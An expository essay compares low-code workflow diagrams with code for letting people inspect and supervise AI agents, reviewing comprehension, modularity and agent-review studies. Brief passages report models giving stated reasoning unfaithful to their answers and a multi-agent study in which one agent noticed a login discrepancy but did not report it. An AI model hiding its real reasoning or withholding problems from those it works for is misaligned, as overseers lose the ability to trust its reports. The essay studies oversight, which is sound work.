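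Designers seem to know that diagrams need explanation. The 6,003 public workflows in Tang and colleagues' collection contain 104,743 nodes that do something and 37,438 that don't, such as sticky notes and placeholders, or about 17 and 6 per workflow. Sticky notes are useful, but they are only comments, so a note can still state a $100 limit after the limit has changed. A careful reviewer of an average workflow therefore has to open about 17 nodes one at a time, and can't easily see the settings of two nodes side by side.

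Hiding detail also makes a diagram useful. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a blog about software research, lists the ability to hide low-level items as a strength of visual languages in its summary of later work by Green and Petre. A manager who wants to know what happens to large refunds is better off not seeing the retry settings. This is a problem only if she believes the diagram shows the whole agent.

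Code can also make it hard to see what an agent will do. In *Agent-Native by Design*, Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues (2026) wrote a coding agent with LangGraph in which a model chooses the next step after testing. The possible next steps are declared in three places: the format of the model's answer, the descriptions in its prompt, and the edges of the graph. If a programmer adds an edge but forgets the other two, the graph contains a route that the model can never choose, and someone reading only the edges would wrongly think the agent could take it. The researchers are promoting their own language, which needs only one declaration, so they had reason to pick an awkward example, but it is a realistic one. All three declarations are still in the text, where a search for the step's name will find them.

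### Crossing edges and small screens

A graph lacks the single obvious reading order of a page of code, so the reader has to follow its edges by eye and may switch to the wrong line where two cross. Participants in Kiper and colleagues' study complained about this problem in the gates notation. Careful layout can remove many crossings but not all of them. For example, if three agent nodes each connect to the same three tools, every layout on a flat canvas has at least one crossing, a standard result in graph theory.

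Kiper and colleagues changed the gates notation so that clicking on a condition or an action highlighted the wires attached to it. The mean time fell from 193 seconds to 92 in a new group of programmers, or to 104 after adjusting for that group being quicker in general. So a good deal of the trouble with gates came from tracing lines. Reading the improved diagram was still slower than reading text, which had taken the first group 57 and 67 seconds. The highlighting also works only in a live tool, so it doesn't help an auditor who receives a screenshot.

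Screen space is a separate limit. Zooming out far enough to see a large graph makes the labels too small to read, and zooming in hides where the edges go. The reader then has to remember the missing part, and It Will Never Work in Theory quotes Green and Petre's warning about "severe demands on working memory". Changing a crowded diagram is slow, too. In the same work, adding new code to an existing program took 508 seconds in LabVIEW, partly, one imagines, because the programmer had to move other things out of the way. (Grouping nodes into modules is the usual remedy, and it has its own costs.)

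Diagrams can therefore become unmanageable, as critics say, but it is less clear how often agent builders run into this problem. A workflow with the average seventeen working nodes will fit on a large monitor, but that average comes from templates that people chose to share, and a company's own workflows may be much bigger. Blackwell and colleagues found few experiments on how diagrams scale, and they mention a prediction that the most successful visual languages would be those used for small jobs.

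### Comparing one version with the next

In practice, people mostly review changes. A colleague who has already read the refund agent wants to know what is different. For the coded graph, standard tools show the old line containing 100 next to the new line containing 1000, along with who changed it and when. The team can require somebody else to approve the change before it takes effect.

Diagrams are at their weakest when people compare two programs. Green and Petre also showed people two programs side by side and asked whether they were the same. According to Arab, people were fastest at comparing two texts and slowest at comparing two diagrams, by a surprisingly large margin. Blackwell's review reports that programmers who used LabVIEW commercially in the 1990s worried about how a version-control system could show the differences between two diagrams.

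Tools can make changes to diagrams easier to review. Henley and Fleming (2016) built Yestercode, a tool for visual data-flow languages such as LabVIEW that shows the old version of a diagram beside the new one while the programmer works. A similar tool for agent workflows would have to show changes inside nodes as well as nodes that were added or moved. A buyer can test any low-code tool in a minute by changing one number in a node and checking what the version history shows.

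Teams using n8n can also review changes without the canvas by keeping the workflows' JSON files in an ordinary version-control system and comparing them line by line. That comparison will show the new refund limit, but it will also list the new coordinates of every box that somebody dragged. Because the comparison is in JSON, which few people enjoy reading, the finance manager who was going to review the canvas again depends on a programmer.

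Line-by-line comparison also has limits. In *Understanding Similar Code through Comparative Comprehension*, when two pieces of code had similar languages and structures, developers judged more accurately whether they would behave identically. Comparison therefore suits a small edit to an existing file, but not the script-writing refund agent, whose script for today's customer may have a different structure from yesterday's even if both do the same thing.

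### Tests, types, search and supervision through code

Programmers have other tools for reviewing code. A test can run the limit rule on $99, $100 and $101 and fail if any answer changes. A type checker can report an error if a function that needs a number receives a customer's name. A search for the refund function finds every place that calls it. Language models can also read the code and point out possible problems.

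None of these strictly requires code. Tang and colleagues searched their n8n workflows with a program, and a model can read a JSON file too. Code has a practical lead because programmers have spent decades building and learning tools for it, but a company with no programmers benefits little from this.

Tagliabue and Greco (2025), in *Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents*, make the strongest version of the case for code. They write about data lakehouses, large shared stores that companies use for analysis and AI, and argue that people should run the whole system through code because agents can write it easily and humans can supervise it safely. In their prototype, an agent repairs a broken data pipeline as follows:

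1. The system gives the agent a branch, which reads the live data but keeps everything the agent writes separate from it.
2. The agent reads the error logs, changes the pipeline's code and runs it on the branch.
3. A checking function, written beforehand by the owner of the data, examines the resulting tables and returns true or false.
4. If the answer is true, the system merges the branch into the live data in one operation. The owner can also withhold permission to merge, so that a person has to review the change first.

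In one experiment, several models tried to fix a pipeline that had been deliberately broken with incompatible versions of two software libraries. Success varied a lot between models, but the failed attempts did not harm the lakehouse.

Both authors work for Bauplan Labs, which makes the lakehouse, so they have a commercial interest in their argument, as Berthold has in his. They present the prototype as a demonstration rather than an experiment, and they never test whether people supervise code well. The branch and the check protected the data, and both would work even if nobody could read the agent's code. A low-code tool could offer both. The design makes human review much less work, because the owner has to understand one short checking function instead of every repair, but the check catches only the errors its author thought of.

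### Readable code still has to be read

However, review tools help only if somebody has time to use them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) reports that among 802 developers, pull requests (changes proposed for the main program, which colleagues can examine before they are added) had reached 2.09 times the baseline per active developer. If the requests stay the same size and the team spends no more hours on review, each one gets, on average, less than half as much review time as before.

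For the refund agents, how often new logic appears matters more than whether it is shown as a diagram or code. The coded graph needs a review when somebody changes it, perhaps once a month. The script-writing agent produces a program for every email. At 200 emails a day and two minutes per script, checking them would take six hours and forty minutes a day, nearly a full-time job. Low-code tools can have the same problem. If n8n's assistant can build a workflow from a sentence, a company can create workflows faster than anyone inspects them.

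There is some evidence that generated code needs review. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each to write three scripts an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send templated emails and one to sort files. Claude Code, a coding assistant, then found security flaws in all nine scripts. Every email script, for example, had a weakness that let text in the recipient list interfere with the template. I wouldn't put much weight on the total of 45 flaws, because the prompt asked for no more than five per script and Claude Code evidently hit that limit every time. Some of the entries, such as "dead code", are hardly dangerous, and no human expert checked the findings. Model reviewers can easily produce long lists of concerns, but a person then has to decide which of them matter.

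Kahn and Hastings assume that office workers won't spot such flaws. This is plausible, but they didn't test any office workers. Direct evidence on how well non-programmers understand generated code is hard to find. In *Towards a Theory of Factors That Influence Text Comprehension of Code Documents*, Rein, Taeumel and Hirschfeld (2020) note that people often consider source code too difficult for untrained readers, and that it remains unclear what makes it difficult. The engineers and technical managers in Kiper and colleagues' study coped well with text when it consisted of a few short rules in plain words. Curtis and colleagues (1989) similarly found that professional programmers did about as well with a restricted, regular kind of English as with symbols, and worst with ordinary prose. The shop's finance manager might find five lines of that restricted English more useful than the Python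 file or the full canvas. Those lines would be generated from whichever graph actually runs, and would state when the agent pays and when it asks.

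## What dividing an agent into modules shows and hides

When a workflow gets too big to fit on the screen, designers usually group its nodes into modules. The shop could put the order lookup, the $100 test, the staff approval and the payment into one box labelled "Refund". Its finance manager would then see a short row of boxes instead of the full graph. How much this helps her understand the agent depends on how much of the box's contents she can safely ignore.

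### What a module is

A *module* is a part of a system with an interface, which is everything the other parts may rely on, and an inside that someone reading the other parts can ignore. The idea goes back to Parnas (1972). *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* treats a module as a "responsibility assignment", not just a piece of program. In the design Parnas preferred, each module hides one decision from all the others, such as how the system stores its data. One expected benefit of modules was being able to study a system one module at a time, as an inspector of an agent would like to do.

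Parnas's example is a small indexing program that takes lines of text, makes every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design has a module for each step (input, rotation, sorting and output) and a controller that runs them in order. These modules share tables in memory, so changing how the characters are stored would mean changing every module. In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the lines, and the others call its functions to get a particular character of a particular word. The same change then affects only the storage module.

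The conventional design is also harder to study in pieces, because readers can't understand the tables that the output step uses without knowing how the earlier steps work. Parnas presented the claim that the alternative avoids this problem as his "subjective judgment" and didn't test it on readers.

Parnas concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to begin dividing a system into modules from a flowchart. This is a problem for low-code tools, whose nodes are mostly processing steps. Suppose the shop's database starts recording amounts in cents instead of dollars. The If node, the message to staff, the payment node and the reply all use the amount, so the designer may have to change all four. If one module handled everything to do with amounts, only that module would have to change. Parnas accepted that flowcharts had worked for programs of roughly 5,000 to 10,000 instructions, and the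 problem is unlikely to be serious for a refund agent with a dozen nodes, but it might be for a company with hundreds of workflows that use the same order data.

### Modular code and tangled canvases

Parnas pointed out that his two designs could be identical once assembled into a running program, but would still differ in how people had divided the work and what someone had to know to read one part. Modularity is therefore separate from notation, and a workflow drawn as neat boxes on a canvas may have very little modularity.

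Low-code graphs lose modularity when nodes use values from several steps back, as the shop's email node does with the order number. Coded graphs can lose it too, if every function freely reads and changes fields in LangGraph's shared record. The record then works much like the shared tables in Parnas's conventional design. A program can detect some of the resulting bugs, such as two branches writing to the same field. In either notation, a reviewer can test modularity by choosing one part and listing what she has to know about the others to predict what it will do. If the list is long, the boundary around that part hides little.

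### Experiments on divided diagrams

Business-process diagrams show the steps of a job, such as handling a complaint. Designers often group steps into *subprocesses*, each shown as a single box on the main diagram. Reijers, Mendling and Dijkman (2011) observed in *Human and automatic modularizations of process models to enhance their comprehension* that this widespread practice was not based on solid evidence that it helps readers.

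In 2008, Reijers and Mendling published a test of whether modularity makes process diagrams easier to understand. They prepared two real processes, each with subprocesses and *flattened* into a single diagram, and asked 28 consultants questions about the order of the steps. The form made no significant difference for the first process, but the consultants did better with subprocesses on the second. The second process had been divided into more subprocesses, so the researchers concluded that modularity seems to help. The 2011 paper attributes the benefit to "information hiding", Parnas's term. But two diagrams can differ in many ways besides the number of subprocesses, so this explanation is little more than a plausible guess.

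A larger experiment, with 60 employees of a multinational company and 140 graduate students, gave less encouraging results. Participants read two of the company's processes in one of three forms: flattened, flattened with outlines around related steps, or with each subprocess in a separate diagram. Some questions concerned a single subprocess, some only the main diagram, and some both. People did significantly worse on questions about a single subprocess when the subprocesses were separate, although one would expect separate diagrams to help most there by removing everything irrelevant. There was no significant difference on the other questions. People probably lost time and context moving between diagrams. An outline around related steps avoids that problem because it shows which steps belong together without hiding them.

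In *On the cognitive and behavioral effects of abstraction and fragmentation*, Schreiber, Abbad-Andaloussi and Weber (2024) looked more closely at questions that cross a boundary between modules. They divided a logistics process of 41 activities into six fragments and tracked the eye movements of 46 people who could open only one fragment at a time. Each person judged eight statements about how two activities were related. The two activities were in the same fragment in *local* tasks and in different fragments in *global* tasks.

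| Average | Local tasks | Global tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 98% | 74% |
| Time per task | 54 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Time until the reader had found both activities | 28 seconds | 45 seconds |
| Time spent working out the answer afterwards | 25 seconds | 78 seconds |

The 74% score is worse than it looks because participants were judging statements as correct or incorrect, so guessing would have given about 50%. Participants spent most of the extra time after they had found both activities, so a better search function would solve only the smaller part of the problem. Schreiber and colleagues attribute the difference to the information being spread across fragments. But they had no flattened version for comparison, and questions about distant parts of a process may be harder in any form.

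Zugal, Pinggera and colleagues report in *Assessing the impact of hierarchy on model understandability* that a systematic review found contradictory results on whether modularity makes models easier to understand. The depth of nesting may partly explain this. In experiments on diagrams of a system's possible states, Cruz-Lemus and colleagues (2009) found that the diagrams were harder to understand when modules were nested more deeply.

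The most important questions about an agent are often about the whole workflow. A reader can find out what the reply step does by looking at one module, but has to check every route to the payment node to find out whether the agent can pay anybody without approval. Grouping the refund steps into one box makes the canvas easier for a manager to read, but an auditor then has to open the box to see them.

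### When the module is a model step

An If node is an easy module to rely on because it always selects the same branch for the same number.

A model step can also have a typed interface, but the types constrain only the form of its answer. The refund agent's first model step, for example, might return a record with an order number made of digits and a reason from a fixed list, and the surrounding program can reject anything else. If the customer wrote about order 4417 and the model returns 4471, the record is still valid and the shop may refund the wrong order.

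Free text is a much looser interface. If one model step passes a written summary of the email to another, the second step's output may depend on the summary's tone, a stray date or an instruction from the customer's original message. Nobody can list everything the second step relies on, so it is hard for a reader to know what they can safely ignore.

A model step's behaviour can also vary between runs. To learn how it usually behaves, a reviewer has to run it repeatedly on a varied set of emails and count the errors, because a single test on one sarcastic email shows only what happened that time.

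The contract for a model step, meaning what the designer promises to the other parts, is often only its prompt. A prompt for "the order number the customer is complaining about" describes what the designer wants but doesn't guarantee that the model will return it. If the shop moves to a newer model and keeps the prompt, the record and every other node the same, the step may start classifying late delivery as grounds for a refund. By Parnas's standard, the module doesn't hide the choice of model from the other parts.

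A better contract would include measurements, such as how often the step returned the right order number across 500 past emails. It would also include a rule for cases the step can't settle, such as returning "unclear" when an email mentions two orders. The shop would have to measure again whenever it changed the model or prompt. A reader could then ignore the inside of the step, as long as she kept the error rate in mind.

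### Ten steps that each work 98% of the time

Errors compound across steps. If each step in a ten-step workflow is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. The refund agent has only two model steps, so at the same accuracy the chance that both are right is 0.98², or about 96%. At 200 emails a day, about eight runs a day would still contain an error.

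A check between steps can improve these figures, but how depends on what happens when it finds an error. Suppose a check follows each of the ten steps, catches 90% of wrong outputs and never rejects a right one. It could stop the run and call a person, or rerun the step once and accept the second answer.

| Design | All steps right | Finishes with an unnoticed error | Stops for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
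| No checks | 81.7% | 18.3% | None |
| Check stops the run | 81.7% | 1.7% | 16.6% |
| One retry, right 98% of the time | 97.7% | 2.3% | None |
| One retry, right 50% of the time | 89.5% | 10.5% | None |

Stopping the run exposes most of the errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, though it doesn't make the agent better at the task. For payments, noticing these errors may matter more than a higher success rate.

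The last row is there because a retry is rarely independent of the first attempt. If an email is ambiguous, the same model with the same prompt may well misread it twice. Checking the answer with a second model has a similar weakness, because that model may make the same mistake and approve the wrong answer. A database query that tests whether order 4417 belongs to the sender doesn't depend on how a model interprets the email.

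The errors of different steps are also often related. If all ten steps failed on the same confusing 2% of emails, 98% of runs would succeed, but if no two steps failed on the same email, only 80% would. Each step succeeds 98% of the time in both cases, so testing the steps separately doesn't show how often the whole workflow succeeds. Even 80% may be too high if the designer tested each step on clean emails and real customers write messier ones.

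### Separate contexts and stated reasoning

Dividing a task can also help a reader see how the model reached its final answer, because the intermediate answers may show more of the process. A model's stated reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. When a model writes its reasoning and answer in a single response, the answer may come from something else, such as a hint in the question, and the reasoning may be produced to fit it.

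Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether dividing a question reduces this problem. In one condition, a model reasoned step by step in a single text. In another, it broke the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate context that didn't include the original question, then combined the answers. They cut the stated reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the answer probably didn't depend much on the reasoning. They also added misleading hints to see whether these changed the model's answers.

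Answering in separate contexts made the stated reasoning considerably more faithful by these measures, though the answers were somewhat less accurate than with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. This is encouraging for workflows, where designers can give each model step only the data it needs. But the result is from 2023, before models trained to reason at length before answering became common, and it needs repeating on current models. It also concerns only the link between the steps and the final answer, and it is still as hard as before to inspect why the model gave a particular sub-answer.

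The loss of accuracy can come from withholding information that a step needs. Suppose the refund agent's second model step receives only the order, the outcome and the reason for the refund. A threat in the customer's email can't affect the reply, and a reader can see exactly what the reply was based on. But if the customer mentioned that the parcel was a present for a funeral, that detail won't reach the step either, and it may send a cheerful apology.

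### Failures between components

Some failures don't belong to any single part of a system. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied systems in which several model-driven agents divide a task. Human experts read more than 150 execution traces and sorted the failures into 14 types. A language model then applied these categories to a larger collection of traces.

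Roughly a third of the failures were misalignments between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input, withholding information or acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking. In one example, a supervising agent told another to log in with an email address. The second agent read in the documentation that the login name should be a phone number, but it didn't report this and used the email address anyway. The largest group came from how people had specified and designed the systems, and the rest from missing or inadequate checks on the result.

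These figures are shares of the failures, so they don't measure how often such systems fail. The agents also communicated largely in free text and decided for themselves what to pass on. In a fixed workflow, the designer decides which fields go from one node to the next, which should prevent some of these failures. But if the designer leaves out a field that a later step needs, that information is missing in every run.

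### When reading the parts is enough

A reader can work out what a whole agent does from its modules' interfaces alone if each interface states everything the other modules rely on, each module does what its interface states on the inputs it will actually receive, and the modules affect one another only through their interfaces. If a module relies on a model's output, the reader can do this only to the extent that someone has measured how often that output is right.

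The low-code refund graph can fail this condition even when every module works correctly. Suppose the shop starts selling in Britain. The database node returns the order total, as labeled. The If node checks whether the number it receives is greater than 100. The payment node refunds the number it receives in the currency the customer paid in, as it should. A customer asks for a refund on a £90 order. Since 90 is less than 100, the workflow pays £90 without anyone's approval. At an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound, that is $117, which is over the $100 limit.

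The If node works correctly only if the amount is in dollars, but no interface includes the currency. Both model steps worked correctly, and a reviewer who opened every node would find nothing wrong with any of them. The workflow would pass a type check, because the nodes pass a number to each other as intended, and it would pass tests of the limit at 99, 100 and 101.

The shop could fix this by passing the currency with the amount and converting the amount in the If node, but then every later node that uses the amount would have to handle currencies correctly too. Parnas's approach would be to handle amounts in one module, which would take an order number, do any conversion, and return only whether the refund needs approval.

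## How well people find an agent's errors with a workflow in view

A reviewer could open every node of the refund agent and still miss the currency mistake. Since 2022, several research groups have studied people working with language models whose steps they could see. Most asked participants how well they understood what the system did. One small study gives the clearest count of how often people noticed that a run had gone wrong.

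### Chained steps and a single text box

Wu, Terry and Cai (2022), in *AI Chains*, divided a task among several calls to a language model, with each call's output feeding the next, and showed the steps as a flow chart. In one task, participants had to turn blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions. One step extracted the problems, another made suggestions for each problem, and the last wrote the paragraph. Participants could edit any step's prompt and the results passed between steps. For comparison, they also did the task with a plain text box connected to the same model.

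Twenty employees of a large software company took part. On seven-point scales, they rated the chain higher for control (6.2 against 4.5) and for helping them think the task through (6.0 against 3.6). They also found it significantly more transparent. Two raters who didn't know which interface had produced which result preferred the chained result in 85% and 80% of pairs. The model was far weaker than today's, so the gain in quality might be smaller now.

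The chain also changed how people dealt with poor output. With the text box, they often ran the same prompt again. These reruns made up 51% of their runs on average, compared with 36% in the chain. In the chain, they could look for the step that caused the problem. People making travel flashcards, for instance, deleted irrelevant topics such as education before later steps used them. But the researchers didn't plant any errors or count the ones that participants missed.

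The experiment also changed two things at once. A designer had divided the chain into steps beforehand, and the screen displayed them, while a single prompt has no such steps to display. The result therefore supports dividing a task and showing people the parts, but it doesn't establish whether a flow chart is better than a numbered list. Four participants had trouble seeing how changing one piece would affect the final result, much like the readers of fragmented process diagrams in Schreiber and colleagues' experiment.

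### A graph drawn after the run

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, separated the display from the fixed steps. They let an agent carry out a task in its own way, then gave people a graph of what it had done. Their tool, Trace2Flow, builds the graph from the execution trace in three stages:

1. It matches the tool calls in the trace to known types of node, such as one that lists the files in a folder, and keeps an example of each call's output.
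2. A language model receives the user's prompt, the trace and the matched nodes. It works out which nodes the graph needs, what their settings should be, and which outputs feed which inputs.
3. A compiler turns the model's answer into nodes and edges. It checks that every node in the answer exists and that outputs fit the inputs they lead to. If a check fails, the model gets one more attempt.

The user can then open a node to see its inputs, settings and outputs, or rerun that step alone.

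This graph describes the run but doesn't constrain it. The shop could keep its refund agent loop and still get a graph of how the loop handled a particular email, so some of the readability that Berthold claims for workflows is available for agent loops too. But the graph comes too late to stop a payment, and it covers only one email. At 200 emails a day, somebody would have to choose which graphs to open.

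A graph made this way can also be wrong. If the agent's trace leaves out tool calls, as SWE-agent's did in most of the runs that Dai and colleagues checked, the graph will leave them out too. In the second stage, the model that draws the connections is also given the user's prompt, so it might draw a connection that the prompt called for but the agent never made. The compiler's checks wouldn't catch this, because the graph would still be well formed. Wu, Wang and colleagues refined the translation on the same tasks they used in their user study, so the study doesn't show how people cope with a faulty graph.

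Other researchers also reconstruct workflows from traces. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, work on a system called FlowMind found that generating a workflow can succeed more often after the task is done, from the completed trace. Another system, AgentTrails, draws graphs of how an agent's actions and intermediate data depend on one another. A practical reason to focus on the time after a run is that, in a 2026 study that Wu, Wang and colleagues cite, developers did little monitoring of coding agents while the agents worked and mostly reviewed the results afterwards.

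### Which errors people noticed

The Trace2Flow study had 20 participants aged 18 to 32 who used AI agents at least weekly. Seven of them had recently built or edited a workflow in a tool such as n8n. Each person reviewed two or three finished runs, for a total of 46 sessions. In half the sessions, they had a chat interface with the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the final output. In the other half, they also had the graph. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone with the same task saw the same mistake. Participants judged whether the agent had completed the task successfully.

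People judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%). Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference (p < 0.05), but its size is very uncertain. In the study's statistical model, the odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times higher with the graph, with a margin of error from about 2 times to about 100 times.

| Task | What went wrong | Correct with chat only | Correct with the graph too |
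|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news articles | The prompt sent the relevant articles to a spreadsheet and the irrelevant ones to Slack, instead of the reverse | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Listing books | The prompt didn't ask for non-fiction books to go on a third sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Recording customer reviews | The agent read the reviews already on file but didn't use them to filter out old ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
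| Screening job applicants | The agent treated a fictional place on a CV as a real one in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The graph helped most when the mistake changed the graph's shape. In the news task, the mistake was in the prompt in plain English, but five of the six people with only the chat interface missed it. The graph showed each group of articles going to the wrong destination. In the book task, one participant saw branches for two sheets and said, "There should be a third branch." In the CV task, the graph looked the same whether or not the place existed, so participants had to read the CV and wonder about the place's name. A refund agent that reads order 4471 instead of 4417 makes the same kind of mistake, which doesn't change the graph.

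The customer-review task is the most worrying for anyone who plans to rely on diagrams. The graph showed a step that fetched the old reviews, but nothing connected it to the step that wrote the new rows, and four of the six people who had the graph missed this. A refund agent could make the same mistake by asking staff for approval and then paying regardless of the answer. Its graph would contain a reassuring box labelled "Ask staff", and the reviewer would have to notice that no edge ran from it to the payment.

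How people used the graph mattered, not just whether they had it. In ten of the chat sessions, participants looked only at the final output, and they were right once. One of them said that three CVs went in and three entries came out, "so I assumed it worked". In two sessions, participants looked only at the graph and made no correct judgements. People who looked at both but didn't compare them were right in 4 of 8 sessions.

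Participants did best when they checked one source against another, for example by comparing the prompt with the output, or by rerunning a step and comparing its result with the final output. They reached a correct judgement in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, including 11 of 13 with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Participants chose how to review, so the careful ones may have been better reviewers anyway. But the six correct judgements without a graph suggest that a company could get some of the benefit by teaching reviewers to compare the prompt with the output.

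### What the Trace2Flow results leave open

Every run in the study contained a mistake. Somebody who rejected every run would have had a perfect score, so the study can't show how often a workflow graph leads people to reject good work. With the chat interface, participants did worse than chance, presumably because they assumed the agent had succeeded unless something looked wrong. The graph may have helped them find the mistakes, or it may partly have made them more suspicious. Of those who identified the mistake in the news and book tasks, 70% said the workflow had helped them notice it, which is some evidence for the first explanation. An experiment that mixed good runs with bad ones would separate the two effects.

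The graph also contained information that the chat interface lacked. Participants could open a step and read its inputs and outputs, and one of them valued seeing "the responses to tool calls, not just the final response". Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that the benefit came from organising the information, not just from showing more of it. They may be right, but their design can't separate the two effects. That would require a third group that saw the same inputs and outputs in a plain numbered list.

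The tasks were small but realistic. The researchers based them on real n8n workflows whose longest route had between five and ten steps, and the median for the 10,803 public templates they analysed was eight. The study provides little evidence about a company's larger workflows or about people who don't use AI agents every week, a group that might well include the shop's finance manager.

### Feeling informed and being right

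Wu, Wang and colleagues measured understanding as well as error detection. With the graph, people recalled 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% with only the chat interface, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They rated their understanding at 4.47 out of 5 with the graph and 3.88 without it. On these ratings alone, the chat interface would have looked almost as good as the graph, but people using only the chat interface judged fewer than a third of the runs correctly.

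This is a reason for caution about two other studies that favour workflows, since their evidence on understanding consists of ratings and interviews. *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that operate websites. It runs a task many times with small variations, then writes a workflow based on the successes and failures. It supplements the main steps with condition checks, such as making sure that a form field shows the value the user asked for, and fallback actions for when a check fails. If the fallbacks also fail, the system shows the user where and why the agent got stuck.

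In a preliminary study by Liu and colleagues, six people tried to work out why web agents had failed, using screen recordings and a written list of the intended steps. All six found problems, but they took about five minutes per run, for tasks that took the agent one to three minutes, and weren't always sure of the cause. Liu and colleagues then showed nine people, four of whom had been in the preliminary study, runs by agents with a ReUseIt workflow, with a simpler plan, and with neither. Seven of the nine said the messages in the ReUseIt version helped them understand the agent's actions and problems. Five said the same of the version with the plan, and three said it of the version with neither.

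Nobody scored whether these participants' explanations of the failures were correct. The agents with ReUseIt workflows also succeeded in about 87% of runs on these tasks, compared with 28% for agents that had only the task description in an earlier test, so participants probably had fewer failures to explain. The workflow was text, so any help it gave people did not depend on a canvas.

One participant said "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully" when you know where the checks are. This saves effort as long as the agent fails in familiar ways. But the system derives its checks from past failures, so a new kind of failure may well happen at a step that nobody is watching.

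In *ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025), people demonstrated a task in their browser while the system turned their actions into a graph of subtasks, each with its own agent. Twelve participants aged 20 to 24 did one task this way, one with a graph they built by hand, and one by prompting a single agent. They rated Alloy's workflows 6.5 out of 7 on average for understandability. By their own judgement, 9 of the 12 got a satisfactory result at the first attempt with Alloy, 10 with the hand-built graph and 7 with the prompt. Twelve participants are too few for these differences to mean much.

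Only two of the twelve said afterwards that they had noticed the graph changing beside them while they demonstrated the task. A graph is a weak safeguard if people are busy with something else, and it probably works better when reviewing it is a separate job. The corrections Li and colleagues describe resemble the Trace2Flow results. One user saw from the graph, before running anything, that two independent subtasks should run in parallel. Another found the wrong departure details only in the finished output, then used the graph to locate the node that needed a better prompt.

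### Plans that look right

Some agents show people a plan before they act, which gives the user a chance to stop a bad one. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), by Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju, reports the largest of these experiments, with 248 participants. In a simulated environment, an agent wrote a step-by-step plan for an everyday task, then carried it out one step at a time. The six tasks varied in risk and included booking a flight and paying by credit card. The researchers examined how involving users in the planning and in the execution affected their trust and the result they and the agent achieved together.

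The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took the necessary part in carrying it out. But plans that only seemed plausible easily misled users. (The study's statement that users "mistrust" agents with such plans seems to refer to misplaced trust, not suspicion.) So seeing the steps isn't enough for people to trust an agent the right amount, and a sensible-looking plan may even make them less careful.

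Suppose the agent loop handles a refund by proposing to look up the order, confirm that it is under $100, issue the refund and reply to the customer. The plan is sensible, but it would read the same if the agent were about to look up the wrong order. A person can catch that mistake only during execution, by comparing the actual order number with the email. This is consistent with the CV task in the Trace2Flow study, where seeing the structure added little.

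### When the description becomes the agent

A graph made after a run can also be the starting point for a workflow. In the second half of each Trace2Flow session, participants did a closely related task, such as screening the same applicants for a different job. In the graph condition they edited the graph and ran it again, and in the chat condition they wrote a new prompt while looking at the old one. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph (74%) and 13 of 23 with the prompt (57%). The study is too small to rule out chance as the cause of that gap, or to show that the two methods are equally good. Editing the graph took about six minutes on average, compared with about five and a half for writing a new prompt.

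Nine of the 20 participants preferred editing the graph, six preferred the prompt, and five said it depended, mostly on how much had to change. Adding one branch was easy on the graph, while restructuring the whole task was easier to describe in words. Of the seven people with recent workflow experience, six preferred the graph and none preferred the prompt. Those without it were sometimes afraid of breaking something, and one said of the nodes, "I hesitate to delete or modify things."

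When somebody edits and reruns a graph of what an agent did, the graph determines the steps of the next run, so any mistake left in it will happen again. Suppose the shop saved the graph of a successful refund as a template. If the agent had skipped staff approval because that refund was only $40, the graph would have no approval step, and the template would also issue a $400 refund without approval. Before reusing a graph, a reviewer therefore has to consider cases that didn't come up in the original run.

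### The comparison nobody made

None of these studies compared a workflow with the same logic in readable code. They compared it with a text box, a chat interface, a simpler plan or a hand-built graph, or they varied how much the user was involved. So the studies support giving people a structured view of an agent's steps, but they don't directly test whether a low-code canvas is easier to inspect than code.

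The tools for such a test already exist, since Alloy automatically converts an exported workflow into a Python script. A third group, given a plain list of the same steps, would be worth adding. The list might work surprisingly well. One participant who found the missing sheet in the book task explained that the workflow "logs everything it's doing" and had no step for writing to Sheet 3. A list would also have shown that this step was missing.

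## Checking a workflow's logic by machine before it runs

In one of the Trace2Flow tasks, most people overlooked a step whose results never reached the step that needed them. A program can check every workflow a company owns for missing connections like this before the workflows handle real cases. *Static analysis* means checking a program or workflow from its definition, without running it. It can reveal the most when the designer has fixed the order of the steps, because the definition then contains every route the agent can take.

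### Eight paths or sixty million

A workflow with three yes-or-no branches and no loops has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible paths. The refund graph has three. A small refund goes straight to payment, and a large one goes to a staff member, who approves or refuses it. A reviewer could go through all three paths in a few minutes.

Suppose an agent loop makes ten tool calls, and the model can choose any of six tools each time. That allows 6¹⁰ = 60,466,176 possible sequences, even before counting the different arguments the model could give each tool. Reading them all at one second per sequence would take almost two years.

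A checker can answer many questions about a workflow without listing every path, by visiting each node and edge once. This works even if the workflow contains a loop with an exit, which makes the number of paths unlimited. To find out whether a payment can happen without approval, the checker removes the approval node from its copy of the graph, starts at the trigger and follows every remaining edge. If it still reaches the payment node, it has found a path that skips approval. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can run this check, along with simpler ones for faults such as dead ends, on graphs from four agent frameworks. The tool took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

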